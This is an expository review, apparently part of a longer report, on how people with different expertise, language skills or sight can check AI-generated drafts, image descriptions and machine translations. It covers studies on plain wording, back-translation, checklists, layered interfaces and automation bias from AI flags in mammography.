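About 80% of aircraft maintenance technicians worldwide are not native speakers of English, according to *The case of English for aviation maintenance* (2025). Manufacturers write manuals for them in Simplified Technical English, which combines writing rules with a controlled vocabulary (Flight Safety Foundation, 2007). A similar standard might help the specialist who overlooked "need not exceed". If a hospital's drafts always expressed a limit as "must not exceed", any other wording would stand out.

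Chervak, Drury and Ouellette (1996), in *Simplified English for aircraft workcards*, tested 175 working technicians on instructions in either Simplified English or the original wording. Simplified English significantly improved comprehension, especially for non-native speakers and on difficult instructions. Because everyone tested was a practising technician, the trial comes close to comparing two kidney specialists with similar expertise but different first languages.

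Jahchan and colleagues reviewed this trial and four others from the same decade. Simplified English significantly improved overall comprehension in only two of the five, and in both the improvement was limited to the difficult documents. None showed that it saved time. The researchers who ran the trials concluded that it did no harm where it didn't help. This fits the no-harm version of the claim, but small trials can easily miss a modest loss.

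The evidence that second-language readers gain more is also mixed. Two of the trials tested only non-native speakers, and neither found a significant benefit. *The use of Simplified English to improve task comprehension* (Eckert, 1997) tested 148 students, mechanics and instructors at Mexican aviation schools. *Effect of AECMA simplified English on the comprehension of aircraft maintenance procedures* (Stewart, 1998) tested 41 technical students from 21 countries. Comprehension was somewhat higher with Simplified English in both trials, and the weaker readers in Stewart's trial seemed to gain more than the stronger ones. But only about 20 people read each version in that trial, so it could reliably have detected only a very large effect, of around 0.9 standard deviations.

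Drury's group at the University at Buffalo also studied mistakes in the work itself. Experienced and inexperienced participants did maintenance tasks on a small engine, using instructions in the original wording, Simplified English or a mixture of the two. They made fewer errors with Simplified English and more with the mixture. The benefit did not differ significantly between experienced and inexperienced participants. These results are uncertain evidence that plain wording helps experts perform better, because Jahchan and colleagues list Chervak's 1996 thesis, which seems to describe the same experiment, among the trials without a significant result. The participants were also following correct instructions, whereas a reviewer has to notice when the text itself is wrong.

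Second-language readers may compensate for difficult wording by slowing down. In *Language error in aviation maintenance* (2005), 254 maintenance staff at nine sites in Chinese-speaking countries tended to keep their accuracy constant and adjust their speed. Only one aid, a Chinese translation, made a significant difference, and it made them about 10% faster. In the researchers' wider study of 941 people in four regions, which also tested Simplified English, only translation and language training were effective. If reviewers behave the same way, plainer wording may mainly save them time. Translation may help more, but reviewers who can't read the original can't directly check the translation against it.

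Maintenance crews also have colleagues who usually catch language errors early, because the mechanic asks a question or looks perplexed, according to Flight Safety Foundation. A reviewer working alone has nobody to notice a puzzled look, and a second-language reader who misreads "need not exceed" may not feel puzzled at all. None of these trials asked second-language readers to judge text written by AI.

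### Simpler form, same content

The evidence favours simplifying a draft's form while keeping the content that a reviewer needs to check it. Simplifying the form means moving definitions out of the middle of sentences and using one term for each thing. The draft should keep its numbers, units, exceptions, reasons and technical names, as well as the difference between "must" and "may".

Even a careful rewrite can change what a text claims. Jahchan and colleagues criticise a plain-English website's rewrite of a long sentence about high-quality learning environments as "Children need good schools if they are to learn properly." The original could also cover universities and teaching at home. A reviewer who checks only the short sentence might correctly accept it even if the original, broader claim is false.

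Simple wording, like a clear layout, may also make readers less critical. *From complexity to clarity* cites research in which people judged scientists more intelligent when their work used simple words. Mac and colleagues found no such effect for health information. Readers rated its trustworthiness between 8.3 and 8.4 out of 10 at every grade level.

A hospital can check whether its plain drafts keep enough content before anyone relies on them. Staff would plant known errors in some original drafts, simplify those drafts, and ask a specialist with plenty of time to find the errors in the simplified versions. If simplification has turned a tenfold overdose into "a suitable dose", no reviewer can catch the error.

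## Checking an image or translation one cannot see or read

Plain wording doesn't help a reviewer who can't see or read what it describes. Suppose an AI system adds a description of the chart to the hospital's draft. The blind pharmacist can now read about the chart but can't compare the description with it. A doctor who reads only English has the same problem with a machine translation into Chinese for a patient. A colleague who can see the chart or read Chinese could spot errors that these reviewers can't.

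People who can't see an image or read a text often accept errors in its description or translation because they have no way of finding them. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked 452 museum visitors to match Spanish messages to pictures of places in the museum, using machine translations that were sometimes wrong. One message described stepping on letters in many languages, but the translation made it sound as if the person had written them, so it seemed to refer to a wall of sticky notes instead of a floor covered in letters. The 36 visitors who read Spanish well noticed the errors and chose just as accurately. Visitors with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not changed meanings, and visitors with none noticed neither. The researchers concluded that people relied on bad translations mainly because they didn't know how else to judge them, not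 because they were confident in them.

Reviewers who cannot see an image or read a translation can check it indirectly if the interface gives them information derived from it in a form they can use. Each kind of indirect check misses different errors.

### How blind people check AI descriptions

In *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people who regularly used AI apps to read text and describe their surroundings. All but one were totally blind. The participants had developed their own ways to check the apps. Many first tested an app on things they already knew. One became wary when an app listed tequila brands that a familiar bar didn't sell. Others used touch. For example, an app suggested that a package was an ice pop, but its owner could feel corn cobs through the wrapping. When accuracy mattered most, participants asked sighted people.

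Touch doesn't help with a chart on a screen, and asking a sighted colleague about every figure would take up two people's time. Prior knowledge is more useful to the pharmacist, who would question a dose ten times too high, but it doesn't reveal plausible errors. For example, one participant's app read "10/01" in a work document as October 1st instead of January 10th. Omissions are also hard to notice. The same participant found that the app read out the text of forms without mentioning the checkboxes or the blanks to fill in.

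People miss many errors even when they check deliberately. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which blind and low-vision people identified only half of an app's mistakes in recognising food items, even after repeated attempts, possibly because many packages feel alike. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites a system that let blind people explore an image by touch, in layers. Exploring by touch made them more sceptical of AI errors than reading captions did, although a sceptical user may still not know which statement is wrong.

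Participants in Alharbi and colleagues' study disagreed about whether apps should show confidence ratings. Some would have used them to discard weak results quickly, while others expected the extra information to interrupt their work. Participants also wanted to be able to challenge and correct results.

### Comparing several descriptions

Some participants ran the same picture through a second app. In one case, one app reported a clock and the other a hat. The disagreement showed that at least one description was wrong, but not which one.

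*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) presents a tool that automates this comparison. Three AI models each describe an image three times. Another model splits the nine descriptions into single facts, groups those about the same thing and joins conflicting ones with "or", so a coffee table might have "a marble or glass or wood top". A summary then lists which details match across the models, which conflict and which only some models include.

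Fifteen blind and low-vision people used the tool to look for unreliable claims about nine difficult images, such as blurry photographs and diagrams. They had up to four minutes for each image and received one description of it, a list of all nine descriptions, or the merged version with its summary. The table gives totals for the 45 trials with each format.

| | One description | List of nine | Merged version and summary |
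|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or unverifiable claims identified | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| Sound claims reported by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Average reliability rating out of 7 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 3.9 |

False alarms rose less than correct reports did, so participants weren't just reporting claims at random. But they also had more to find, because nine descriptions contain more wrong claims than one. Converting these counts into hit rates would require knowing how many wrong claims each format contained. All the images were also difficult, which made lower trust appropriate, and the experiment doesn't show whether people would still trust an accurate description of an easy image.

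When participants had several descriptions, inconsistency was the reason for more than nine in ten of their reports. Participants would therefore usually miss errors that all the models share and details that none of them mentions. Suppose each of three models has a 10% chance of misreading a dose on a chart. If their mistakes are independent, all three will misread it 0.1% of the time. If half of each model's mistakes come from a smudge that misleads all three, they will all be wrong at least 5% of the time. Adding more models doesn't solve this problem if they have the same weaknesses.

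### Translating back and scoring quality

A person who can't read a translation can have a machine translate it back and compare the result with the original. This is called back-translation. Consultants who check Bible translations usually rely on it to catch problems, and find it helpful to have more than one version, according to *User Study for Improving Tools for Bible Translation* (2023).

Back-translation can mislead because the second translation step may add errors, making a good translation look bad, or remove them, making a bad one look good. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) cites early research in which the idiom "tit for tat" came back perfectly from a bad translation. This can happen with a word-for-word translation, which may convert back into the original words even if it means nothing in the other language. The paper also cites a study of 52 people in which back-translation made users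 more confident without improving their translations.

Another option is a quality score, which a model calculates from the original and the translation. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023), 65 physicians who knew no Chinese reviewed Google Translate's Chinese versions of 28 sentences from emergency department discharge instructions. They decided whether to give each one to a patient, first without help and then with an aid. Thirty-five saw a back-translation, and the other 30 saw a label, based on a quality score, saying whether the translation kept all, most or only some of the meaning. Bilingual physicians had judged 13 of the translations inadequate and nine to carry at least a moderate clinical risk.

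Back-translation was much better at revealing harmful errors. For a sentence about surgeons draining the patient's knee, 91% of physicians with the back-translation correctly withheld the Chinese version, compared with 37% of those with the quality label. For instructions on taking two antibiotics, the figures were 94% and 53%. The labels rated two of the nine risky translations as fully consistent with the original. The scoring model was trained to predict general translation quality, not the harm that one wrong word can do to a patient.

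However, the quality labels did better overall on a measure that rewarded confident correct decisions and penalised confident wrong ones. Physicians' scores rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with the labels, but the rise from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translation was not significant. The label group did better on adequate translations and the back-translation group on inadequate ones. Back-translation would produce the same pattern if it mainly made physicians more suspicious, so the high detection rates don't prove that it made them better at telling adequate translations from inadequate ones.

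Software can also use back-translation to choose which passages a person should review. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested this on 3,000 English translations of Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. Reviewing the 20% of translations ranked riskiest by back-translation would have caught 139 major errors. A simpler score, based partly on how unusual the source passage was, would have caught 147.

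### Asking both versions the same questions

A reader comparing two whole sentences may skip over a small difference. A question table directs the reader to compare specific details. An AI model writes questions about the original text, then answers them once from the original and once from the back-translation. If the original says to take a tablet twice a day, the question might be how often to take it, and answers of "twice a day" and "every two days" would reveal the error. The table doesn't show errors that the questions don't cover, or translation errors that were corrected in the back-translation.

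Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, tested this table against three other aids: back-translation, an AI-written explanation of the translation's quality, and coloured highlights on doubtful words. Seventy-two English speakers with little or no Spanish judged whether Spanish translations of 20 sentences about COVID-19 were safe to share with a neighbour. Ten were safe and ten needed review. Participants judged each translation first without help and then with one of the four aids. The following rates are calculated from the study's published counts, and a hit means withholding a translation that needed review.

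| Aid | Hit rate, before → after | False-alarm rate, before → after | d′, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words | 47% → 54% | 27% → 25% | 0.53 → 0.76 |
| AI-written explanation | 53% → 68% | 27% → 31% | 0.68 → 0.97 |
| Back-translation | 51% → 62% | 31% → 19% | 0.52 → 1.19 |
| Question table | 54% → 69% | 22% → 15% | 0.86 → 1.53 |

Ki and colleagues found that people made the most accurate decisions with the question table, though not significantly more accurate than with back-translation. The question-table group was already somewhat better before seeing the table, and both aids raised d′ by about 0.67. Both also increased hits and reduced false alarms, so back-translation did more here than make people suspicious. The explanations raised hits about as much as the question table did, but also raised false alarms.

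Highlights helped least, and their effect on accuracy was not significant. They marked words in the Spanish text, which participants couldn't read. No group judged the same sentence twice without an aid, so some of the improvement with every aid may come from judging it a second time. Even with the question table, participants would have shared nearly a third of the translations that needed review.

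The physicians' smaller overall benefit from back-translation may be due to the language or the material. The physicians judged real machine translations into Chinese, whereas researchers had deliberately added critical errors to most of the bad Spanish translations.

### People who can see the image or read both languages

Of these checks, only highlights have good evidence about people who can see the image or read the original themselves. In *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting*, Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat (2023) asked 40 people proficient in Portuguese and English to find serious errors in English translations. Some participants saw highlights on pairs of phrases whose meanings seemed to differ. The software finds these pairs by deleting corresponding phrases from both texts and checking which deletion makes the remaining texts most alike in meaning.

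With the highlights, participants found a significantly larger share of reversed meanings, such as "harms" in place of "benefits". The highlights did not significantly help with cruder errors such as invented phrases, which participants usually noticed anyway. The share of reported errors that were real did not fall. The test somewhat favoured the software, because the accurate translations were ones that its underlying model already rated as equivalent to the originals.

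Professional translators may benefit from highlights too. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), 24 translators corrected machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch, in which the researchers had planted 13 serious errors. Translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of these errors than those without. Only three translators per language worked without highlights, so this estimate is uncertain. Most translators thought the highlights had not helped them find errors, and the highlights did not consistently make them faster.

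xCOMET-XXL, one of the systems that produced these highlights, also produced the ones that did not significantly help participants in Ki and colleagues' study. The studies differ in language, text and task, but the same aid might plausibly help experts more, because a translator can read a highlighted Italian word and decide whether it is wrong, while someone who knows no Italian learns only that the software marked it as a possible error.

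In one study, AI highlights did not stop experts from finding other errors, but may have made their overall judgements less reliable. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tested whether highlights drew professional translators' attention away from the rest of the text. The translators marked errors and then gave each translation an overall score. The researchers inserted nonsense into some translations and left it unhighlighted. Translators who saw AI highlights elsewhere marked the nonsense in 71% of cases, compared with 56% without highlights. But they gave the damaged version a lower score than the intact one only 76% of the time, compared with 86% without highlights.

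Nobody seems to have tested whether back-translation or question tables help people who read both languages, or whether comparing AI descriptions helps people who can see the image. Chen, Iyer and Pavel cite research in which sighted people trusted a language model less after seeing several of its answers, but it concerned text and measured trust. *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations* (2026) describes a task that would suit a test of the image question. Forty volunteers had 15 seconds per image to find a single wrong word in its description, if there was one. A new trial could show half of the volunteers where several AI descriptions disagree.

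Sighted specialists may benefit too, since they may skim a chart and accept a wrong description of it. If the interface shows that the models' descriptions differ on whether a curve peaks at 6 or 8 mg, a specialist can look at the chart and settle the question in seconds. This information may therefore be more useful to the specialist than to the blind pharmacist, who would know that the value was doubtful but would still need another way to find the right one.

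Reading nine descriptions takes much longer than looking at one chart, though, so a sighted reviewer would probably want to see only the disagreements. Back-translation is less useful to a physician who reads Chinese, because the Chinese text is better evidence than a machine's English version of it. It could even do harm if the physician saw a perfect-looking English sentence and skipped the Chinese.

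## Step-by-step guidance, its cost to experts, and layered interfaces

Back-translations and question tables give reviewers information they lack. An interface can also provide step-by-step guidance on how to check. For the hospital's draft, the steps might be for the administrator to find the patient's kidney function, look up the highest safe dose at that level and compare it with the dose in the draft. The kidney specialist does all this from memory, and research on learning suggests that having to read the steps could make the specialist's work worse.

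### How help gets in the way

Psychologists explain the expertise reversal effect in terms of working memory, which holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment. Working memory can hold only a few unfamiliar items at once (Kalyuga, 2007, *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*). To the administrator, the drug, dose, units and kidney measurement are all separate items, and working out what to do with them by trial and error soon fills working memory. Guidance helps by giving novices the next step.

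Experts have organised knowledge in long-term memory that lets them treat many details as one familiar pattern and directs their attention to what matters next. Step-by-step guidance gives them a second set of directions. Working out whether the two sets agree takes effort and leaves less working memory for the task, especially if experts can't ignore the guidance.

In a 1998 experiment by Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller, trainees studied electrical wiring diagrams with or without embedded explanations. At first, trainees who had the explanations scored 1.89 standard deviations higher on a fault-finding test. After intensive training, those who had only the diagrams scored 0.88 standard deviations higher and found their material easier. By then the trainees knew what the explanations said, but those who had them still had to read them and relate them to what they knew.

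Full reversals like this one are less common than partial ones, in which guidance makes a significant difference to only one of the two groups. Experts therefore often do about as well with guidance as without it, although small experiments can miss a modest drop in their performance.

The effect of guidance also depends on how difficult the material is. In a chemistry simulation that Kalyuga describes, when pupils had to consider only two quantities at a time, pictures such as a burner for temperature helped those who knew little science and hindered those who knew more. When they had to consider three, the pictures helped both groups. A specialist might likewise benefit from guidance on a draft hard enough to strain their working memory.

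### Evidence from students

Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod (2025) combined 60 studies of the effect, with 176 effect sizes and almost 6,000 learners. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* summarises the results. Students with little prior knowledge learned more with high support than with low support, by 0.505 standard deviations, while students with a lot of prior knowledge learned less, by 0.428. If scores follow a normal curve, the average student with high support did better than about 69% of low-support students in the low-knowledge group, but only about 33% in the high-knowledge group. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. Few of the studies covered primary schools.

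These are learning outcomes among students, and they don't measure how well professionals detect errors. Kalyuga uses "expert" for anyone who can fluently perform a narrow class of tasks, so even preschool children can be experts at paper folding. A kidney specialist knows far more than these students did and may be better at skipping unnecessary steps.

Students also usually take the test after the support is removed, so part of their loss may come from having had less practice at solving problems themselves. That matters less to a reviewer who has the guidance while checking. But the effort of reconciling two sets of directions would affect a reviewer immediately.

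Most comparisons of experts and novices can't rule out other differences between the groups. *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) reports an experiment that avoided this problem with 93 students learning statistical data analysis. Students chosen at random became the "experts" by reading an introductory text with extra examples and illustrations. Explanations in a computer program then produced the reversal when students had to apply what they had learned to new problems, but not when they had to remember it. The result suggests that prior knowledge itself can cause the effect, although reading a better introduction is very different from medical training.

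In work that Kalyuga reviews, Yeung and colleagues (1998) compared printing definitions directly above difficult words with putting them in a glossary at the end. Definitions above the words slightly improved comprehension for pupils in remedial classes for second-language speakers of English, by 0.13 standard deviations, but reduced it for more knowledgeable pupils by 0.53 standard deviations.

### Players working with an AI partner

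Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, measured people's performance while they could see the help. In Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building with them, 30 people each built a house with an AI partner that collected materials and made some of the parts. Each person built the house three times: with no explanation of the partner's behaviour, with a short status text about its current action, and with a decision tree, a diagram of the rules it used to choose its actions. The researchers timed each build.

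Everyone had at least 20 hours of experience with the game. The researchers divided participants by how fast they had built the house alone, which gave 17 experts and 13 novices. Novices finished significantly faster with the status text than with no explanation. They were also faster with it than with the decision tree, which gave them no significant benefit. When the researchers combined the two types of explanation, experts were significantly slower with explanations than without them. Experts also took longer when the display included the partner's guess about what the human was doing in addition to the rules for its own actions.

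In a separate experiment, 48 people watched the game and answered questions about it. Only the decision tree significantly improved their predictions of what the partner would do next. Yet it did not make either group of builders faster, probably because reading it took attention away from building. The builders still rated the partner with the decision tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the one without explanations.

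The groups were small, and the researchers formed them only after seeing the data. Speed in a game also differs from error detection, because a player who stops to read loses time at once, while a reviewer can read an explanation and return to an unchanged draft. Guidance may therefore hinder expert reviewers less.

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026), a follow-up study, used the cooking game Overcooked with 38 participants, mostly experienced gamers. The 24 who received text or spoken explanations of what their AI partner was doing averaged 114 points, compared with 125 for those without explanations. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.136), and the study was too small to detect a moderate effect reliably. It also had no separate group of novices, so it could not test for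 a reversal.

Participants with explanations improved by 9.3 points per session and those without by 4.6, though this difference was not significant either. If the scores are averages over the four sessions, then at these rates the group with explanations started about 18 points behind and finished about 4 behind. Any disadvantage for experienced players might therefore be mostly temporary.

### Checklists for reading heart recordings

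Medical checklists provide more direct evidence, because doctors have used them to find errors in their own work. *Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions* (Sibbald, de Bruin and van Merrienboer, 2013) tested 15 cardiology fellows with 8 to 11 years of experience in reading electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The fellows interpreted 12 difficult ECGs unaided, then rechecked six without a checklist and six with one that listed items such as the heart's rate and rhythm.

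The fellows corrected 1.8% of their errors without the checklist and 19.2% with it. Both missed diagnoses and wrong ones counted as errors, so the fellows could not have achieved this just by listing more diagnoses. They did not find using the checklist significantly more demanding, but rechecking took 63 seconds per ECG instead of 35. The checklist always came second, so practice may explain some of the benefit.

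The researchers had expected the checklist to harm experts who used it from the start, because it might disrupt their usual approach, but it did not seem to harm them. The fellows made 1.08 errors per ECG when they used it on six new recordings, compared with 1.58 in their unaided readings.

Rechecking with a list may help because people look more thoroughly. In *Why verifying diagnostic decisions with a checklist can help* (Sibbald, de Bruin and colleagues, 2015), 16 cardiology residents corrected 0.27 errors per ECG with a checklist and 0.04 when told only to check their interpretation. Eye tracking showed that with the checklist, they looked at more parts of the recording and examined each part more closely. They also spent about 50% longer on it, so the extra time may account for some of the benefit.

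*Finding and fixing mistakes* (Sibbald, De Bruin and van Merrienboer, 2014) tested a similar checklist with a group that included less experienced people. Medical students, residents and cardiology fellows interpreted ten ECGs and then rechecked them with the checklist.

| Group | Errors per person at first | Errors corrected | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 novices | 32.4 | 2.6 | 8.0% |
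| 20 intermediates | 30.5 | 1.6 | 5.2% |
| 8 experts | 16.5 | 0.5 | 3.0% |

The experts' gain was indistinguishable from zero, and the groups' gains did not differ significantly. With only eight experts, the study can't show whether the checklist helped them. Nobody rechecked without the checklist, so even the novices' gain may have come from rechecking alone.

In one trial, a checklist did not help doctors who lacked specialist knowledge. Costa-Orvay, Martin-Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists*, randomly assigned 31 primary care paediatricians to read ten children's ECGs with or without a list of ten warning signs for sudden cardiac death. Those with the checklist detected 72.5% of the dangerous ECGs, with a false-alarm rate of 16.7% (d′ = 1.57), compared with 79.2% and 20.3% for those without it (d′ = 1.65). None of the differences were significant.

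Costa-Orvay and colleagues suggest that a checklist may not be enough when the main problem is a lack of expertise. One checklist item was whether the angle between two electrical axes exceeded 90 degrees, which helps only someone who can measure that angle. By contrast, AHRQ, a US government agency for healthcare research, notes that some studies have found checklists more effective for novices than for experts.

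The type of guidance may explain part of this conflict. Sibbald and colleagues cite evidence that experts more often overlook information, while novices more often form a wrong hypothesis. A reminder to look at every chart could help a specialist who knows how to read charts but skipped one. It would help the administrator less, because they need to learn how to read the charts. The expertise reversal effect is a stronger reason to withhold detailed instructions from experts than to withhold brief reminders. However, none of these doctors were checking an AI system's work.

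### Layers and who chooses them

The usual remedy is a layered interface, which shows a short version first and more detail on request. *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026) describes one for a system that classifies healthcare reviews. Users first see a plain-language summary of the system's decision. They can expand it to see which passages influenced the decision, then open a ranked list of the features that mattered most. A related remedy is fading, which reduces support as the user's skill grows.

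Experts may need less guidance but more information about methods, so a single scale from simple to detailed doesn't suit every reviewer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that medical and other domain experts wanted AI systems to explain their statistical methods, while lay users in some studies wanted only results. The specialist who trained in Japanese might want help with English phrases but no advice about kidneys. A "beginner" setting would add unwanted medical hints, and an "expert" setting would remove the language help. Separate controls for language help, checking steps and calculations would suit this specialist better.

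A layered interface also needs a way to decide which layer each reviewer sees. Reviewers can choose for themselves, but those who most need help may not realise it. According to Kalyuga, giving learners control over their instruction has harmed learning more often than it has improved it, and works best for learners who already know the subject. Guidance that is easy for experts to ignore is also easy for novices to miss. Several Overcooked players did not notice the text explanations until later sessions. Everyone who received spoken explanations noticed them, but felt a weaker bond with their AI partner than players who had text or no explanations.

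Software can choose instead, if it can measure skill. Kalyuga describes quick tests in which students judge whether possible steps in solving a problem are correct. In physics and mathematics, scores on these tests correlated at 0.71 and 0.75 with a longer assessment of the same students' problem solving. Students learned 0.46 standard deviations more from an algebra tutorial that used another quick test to adjust its support than from one that did not adjust.

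Judging whether a step is correct is similar to reviewing. An oversight tool could therefore plant known errors in some drafts and withdraw guidance from reviewers who reliably catch them without rejecting sound statements. Measuring skill by speed or length of use would be much riskier. After a year, the administrator may move through the tool quickly but still be unable to judge a dose. A careless reviewer who accepts everything would also be fast, and so would lose guidance.

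Removing guidance at the wrong pace can also hurt learning. Reisslein (2005), in a dissertation that Kalyuga reviews, gave engineering students worked solutions to circuit problems and gradually removed steps for them to fill in. Students with little knowledge did 1.30 standard deviations better when the steps were removed slowly rather than quickly, while more knowledgeable students did 0.47 standard deviations worse at the slow pace than at the fast one.

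Assigning layers by job title is simple, but a kidney specialist may still need a lot of help with the draft's statistics. As a compromise, software could suggest a layer and let the reviewer change it. In a pilot study of dietetics training that Kalyuga cites, learners who chose from tasks preselected by software scored 0.25 standard deviations higher than learners whose tasks the software chose for them.

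The interface could also keep its checklist closed until the reviewer has made a first judgement, as in the ECG studies. Specialists could then use their own approach before comparing it with the list. Novices might need the guidance earlier, since a first attempt without it may give them little to build on.

### What trials of layered explanations measured

Some evidence supports showing a short explanation first and hiding further detail from people who don't need it. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a 2018 experiment with 100 people in which longer explanations slowed participants down and made them less satisfied. However, a reviewer might have to open the hidden detail to find an error.

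Varying the explanations automatically has had less encouraging results. *Less or More* (2025) tested explanations of AI recommendations on very small screens. People took longer to choose a recommendation with an explanation, but structured explanations slowed them less than unstructured ones. Participants were less satisfied with the AI's recommendations when structured explanations appeared adaptively than when they were always on, possibly because people find it harder to rely on help that appears only some of the time.

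In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), ten experts and ten novices used a tool that presented three kinds of explanation either one after another or all together. This is close to the two-by-two trial needed to test the claim about experts, but each combination had only five people, so the study could reliably detect only very large differences. It also focused on usability and satisfaction. The planned evaluation of the layered healthcare-review system will measure understanding, trust, effort and willingness to rely on the system, all of which could improve even if reviewers still accept a wrong dose.

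### Whether layers still put the least expert first

What reviewers see by default largely determines whether a layered interface is still designed for the least expert. If the draft opens with the checking steps visible and the specialist can close them, the administrator gets help without having to look for it. If it opens with a dense technical view and a small "help" button, the design favours the specialist, even though both versions contain the same material. The controls must also work with a screen reader, or the blind pharmacist will be unable to reach the hidden detail.

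The first layer has to contain enough information for a reviewer to check the recommendation, because a hurried reviewer may never open the others. If it showed the dose, the patient's kidney function and the recommended limit together, both the administrator and the specialist could compare them immediately. A second layer could explain how the limit was derived.

Layers make the no-harm version of the claim more plausible, because experts can close guidance that gets in their way. They provide less support for the strong version. If specialists perform well only after closing everything the designers added for the administrator, the hospital has in effect built two interfaces in one product. That may still be cheaper than maintaining two products, and specialists can reopen the guidance for an unfamiliar drug.

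A trial should therefore let experts open and close layers as they would at work and record which ones they use. These records would show whether any gain in error detection came with the checklist open or closed.

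## Automatic flags that point to possible errors

A flag points to a possible error in a particular place, such as one dose in the hospital's draft, whereas a checklist leaves the reviewer to find the error. Flags draw attention to the places they mark and suggest that nothing is wrong elsewhere.

Most of the evidence comes from radiology, where software marks suspicious places on an image. The people reading these images are looking for disease, not checking an AI system's work, but the tasks have a similar structure. Missing a cancer is like accepting a wrong output, and calling back a healthy patient for more tests is a false alarm.

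### How flags change a search

Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms (breast X-rays), half of which showed cancer. With AI support, the radiologists looked longer at the area around a cancer (5.4 seconds against 4.4) and looked directly at less of the breast (9.5% against 11.1%). Their accuracy, measured as the chance that a reader rates a random cancer case as more suspicious than a random healthy one, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. The narrower search therefore helped on average, but it could hurt when the software misses a cancer.

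Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, tested this with 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. They deliberately included 20 cancers that an older detection program had failed to mark. Twenty readers saw the program's marks, and 19 others read the same cases without them. When a cancer case had no marks at all, readers with the program made the right decision 21% of the time, compared with 46% for those without it. When the program had marked only the wrong places, the figures were 53% and 66%.

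Readers with the program also called back fewer healthy patients (10% against 14%), so they may have become more reluctant to call anyone back. That doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, because their overall hit rate was 52%, against 68% without the program, and their d′, which measures how well readers tell sick patients from healthy ones, was also lower (about 1.33 against 1.55). The researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random, but the group with the program included more radiologists and might have been expected to do better.

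Alberdi and colleagues suggest two explanations. Readers may have searched unmarked images less carefully, or they may have noticed something doubtful and dismissed it because the program had not marked it.

Modern software can have a similar effect on experienced readers. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. Of 14 cancers that the AI system had missed, the readers caught a median of 71% without the system and 39% with it. They all read the cases first without AI and then with it six weeks later, so the order may have affected the results, though remembering the cases should have helped them the second time.

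Missing flags do not always have this effect. In Zouhar and colleagues' experiment, professional translators found more of the unhighlighted nonsense when the software highlighted other passages. However, nonsense is obvious to anyone who reads the sentence, unlike a faint shadow on a mammogram, which is easy to dismiss.

### Why most flags can be false

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. A tool flags 90% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the right ones. That makes 18 true flags and 98 false ones, so about one flag in six points to a real error. Of the 884 outputs without a flag, two are wrong.

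False flags outnumber true ones here because far more outputs are right than wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem with brain aneurysms, which about 2% of people have.

Reviewers have a reason to skip unflagged outputs because few of them contain errors. A reviewer who checks everything might catch 16 of the 20 errors. If they check only the 116 flagged outputs and still recognise 80% of the errors they see, they will read 88% less but catch only about 14 errors. To catch 16, they would have to recognise 89% of the flagged errors.

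### When the tool and the reviewer miss the same errors

If this reviewer continues to check everything, flags can help only with the four errors the reviewer would otherwise miss. If the two errors the tool misses are among those four, flags can help the reviewer catch at most two more. If the reviewer would have caught both of the tool's missed errors alone, flags can help with all four, but the reviewer may now overlook the two unflagged errors.

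A non-expert who misses 12 of the 20 errors has more to gain, because the tool flags at least ten of those. They also have less to lose, since they would have caught fewer of the unflagged errors anyway. The overall effect on a reviewer's hit rate is:

change in hit rate = f × g − (1 − f) × l

Here f is the share of errors that the tool flags, g is the reviewer's gain in hit rate on flagged errors, and l is their loss on unflagged ones. If the tool flags 90% of errors, a gain of 5 percentage points on those outweighs any loss below 45 points on the rest. If it flags only a third, as in Alberdi and colleagues' test, a loss half as large as the gain cancels it. Flags are therefore more likely to harm experts on difficult cases if the tool also flags a smaller share of the errors in those cases.

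Newer mammography systems seem to make somewhat different errors from people. In a Dutch study described by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), AI missed some cancers that radiologists caught but found a similar number that radiologists missed. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's system on 115,973 UK mammograms. The system detected 25% of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a screening missed them. Flagging these cancers could help, but only if the person reading the mammogram believes the flag.

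### Mammography software and the best readers

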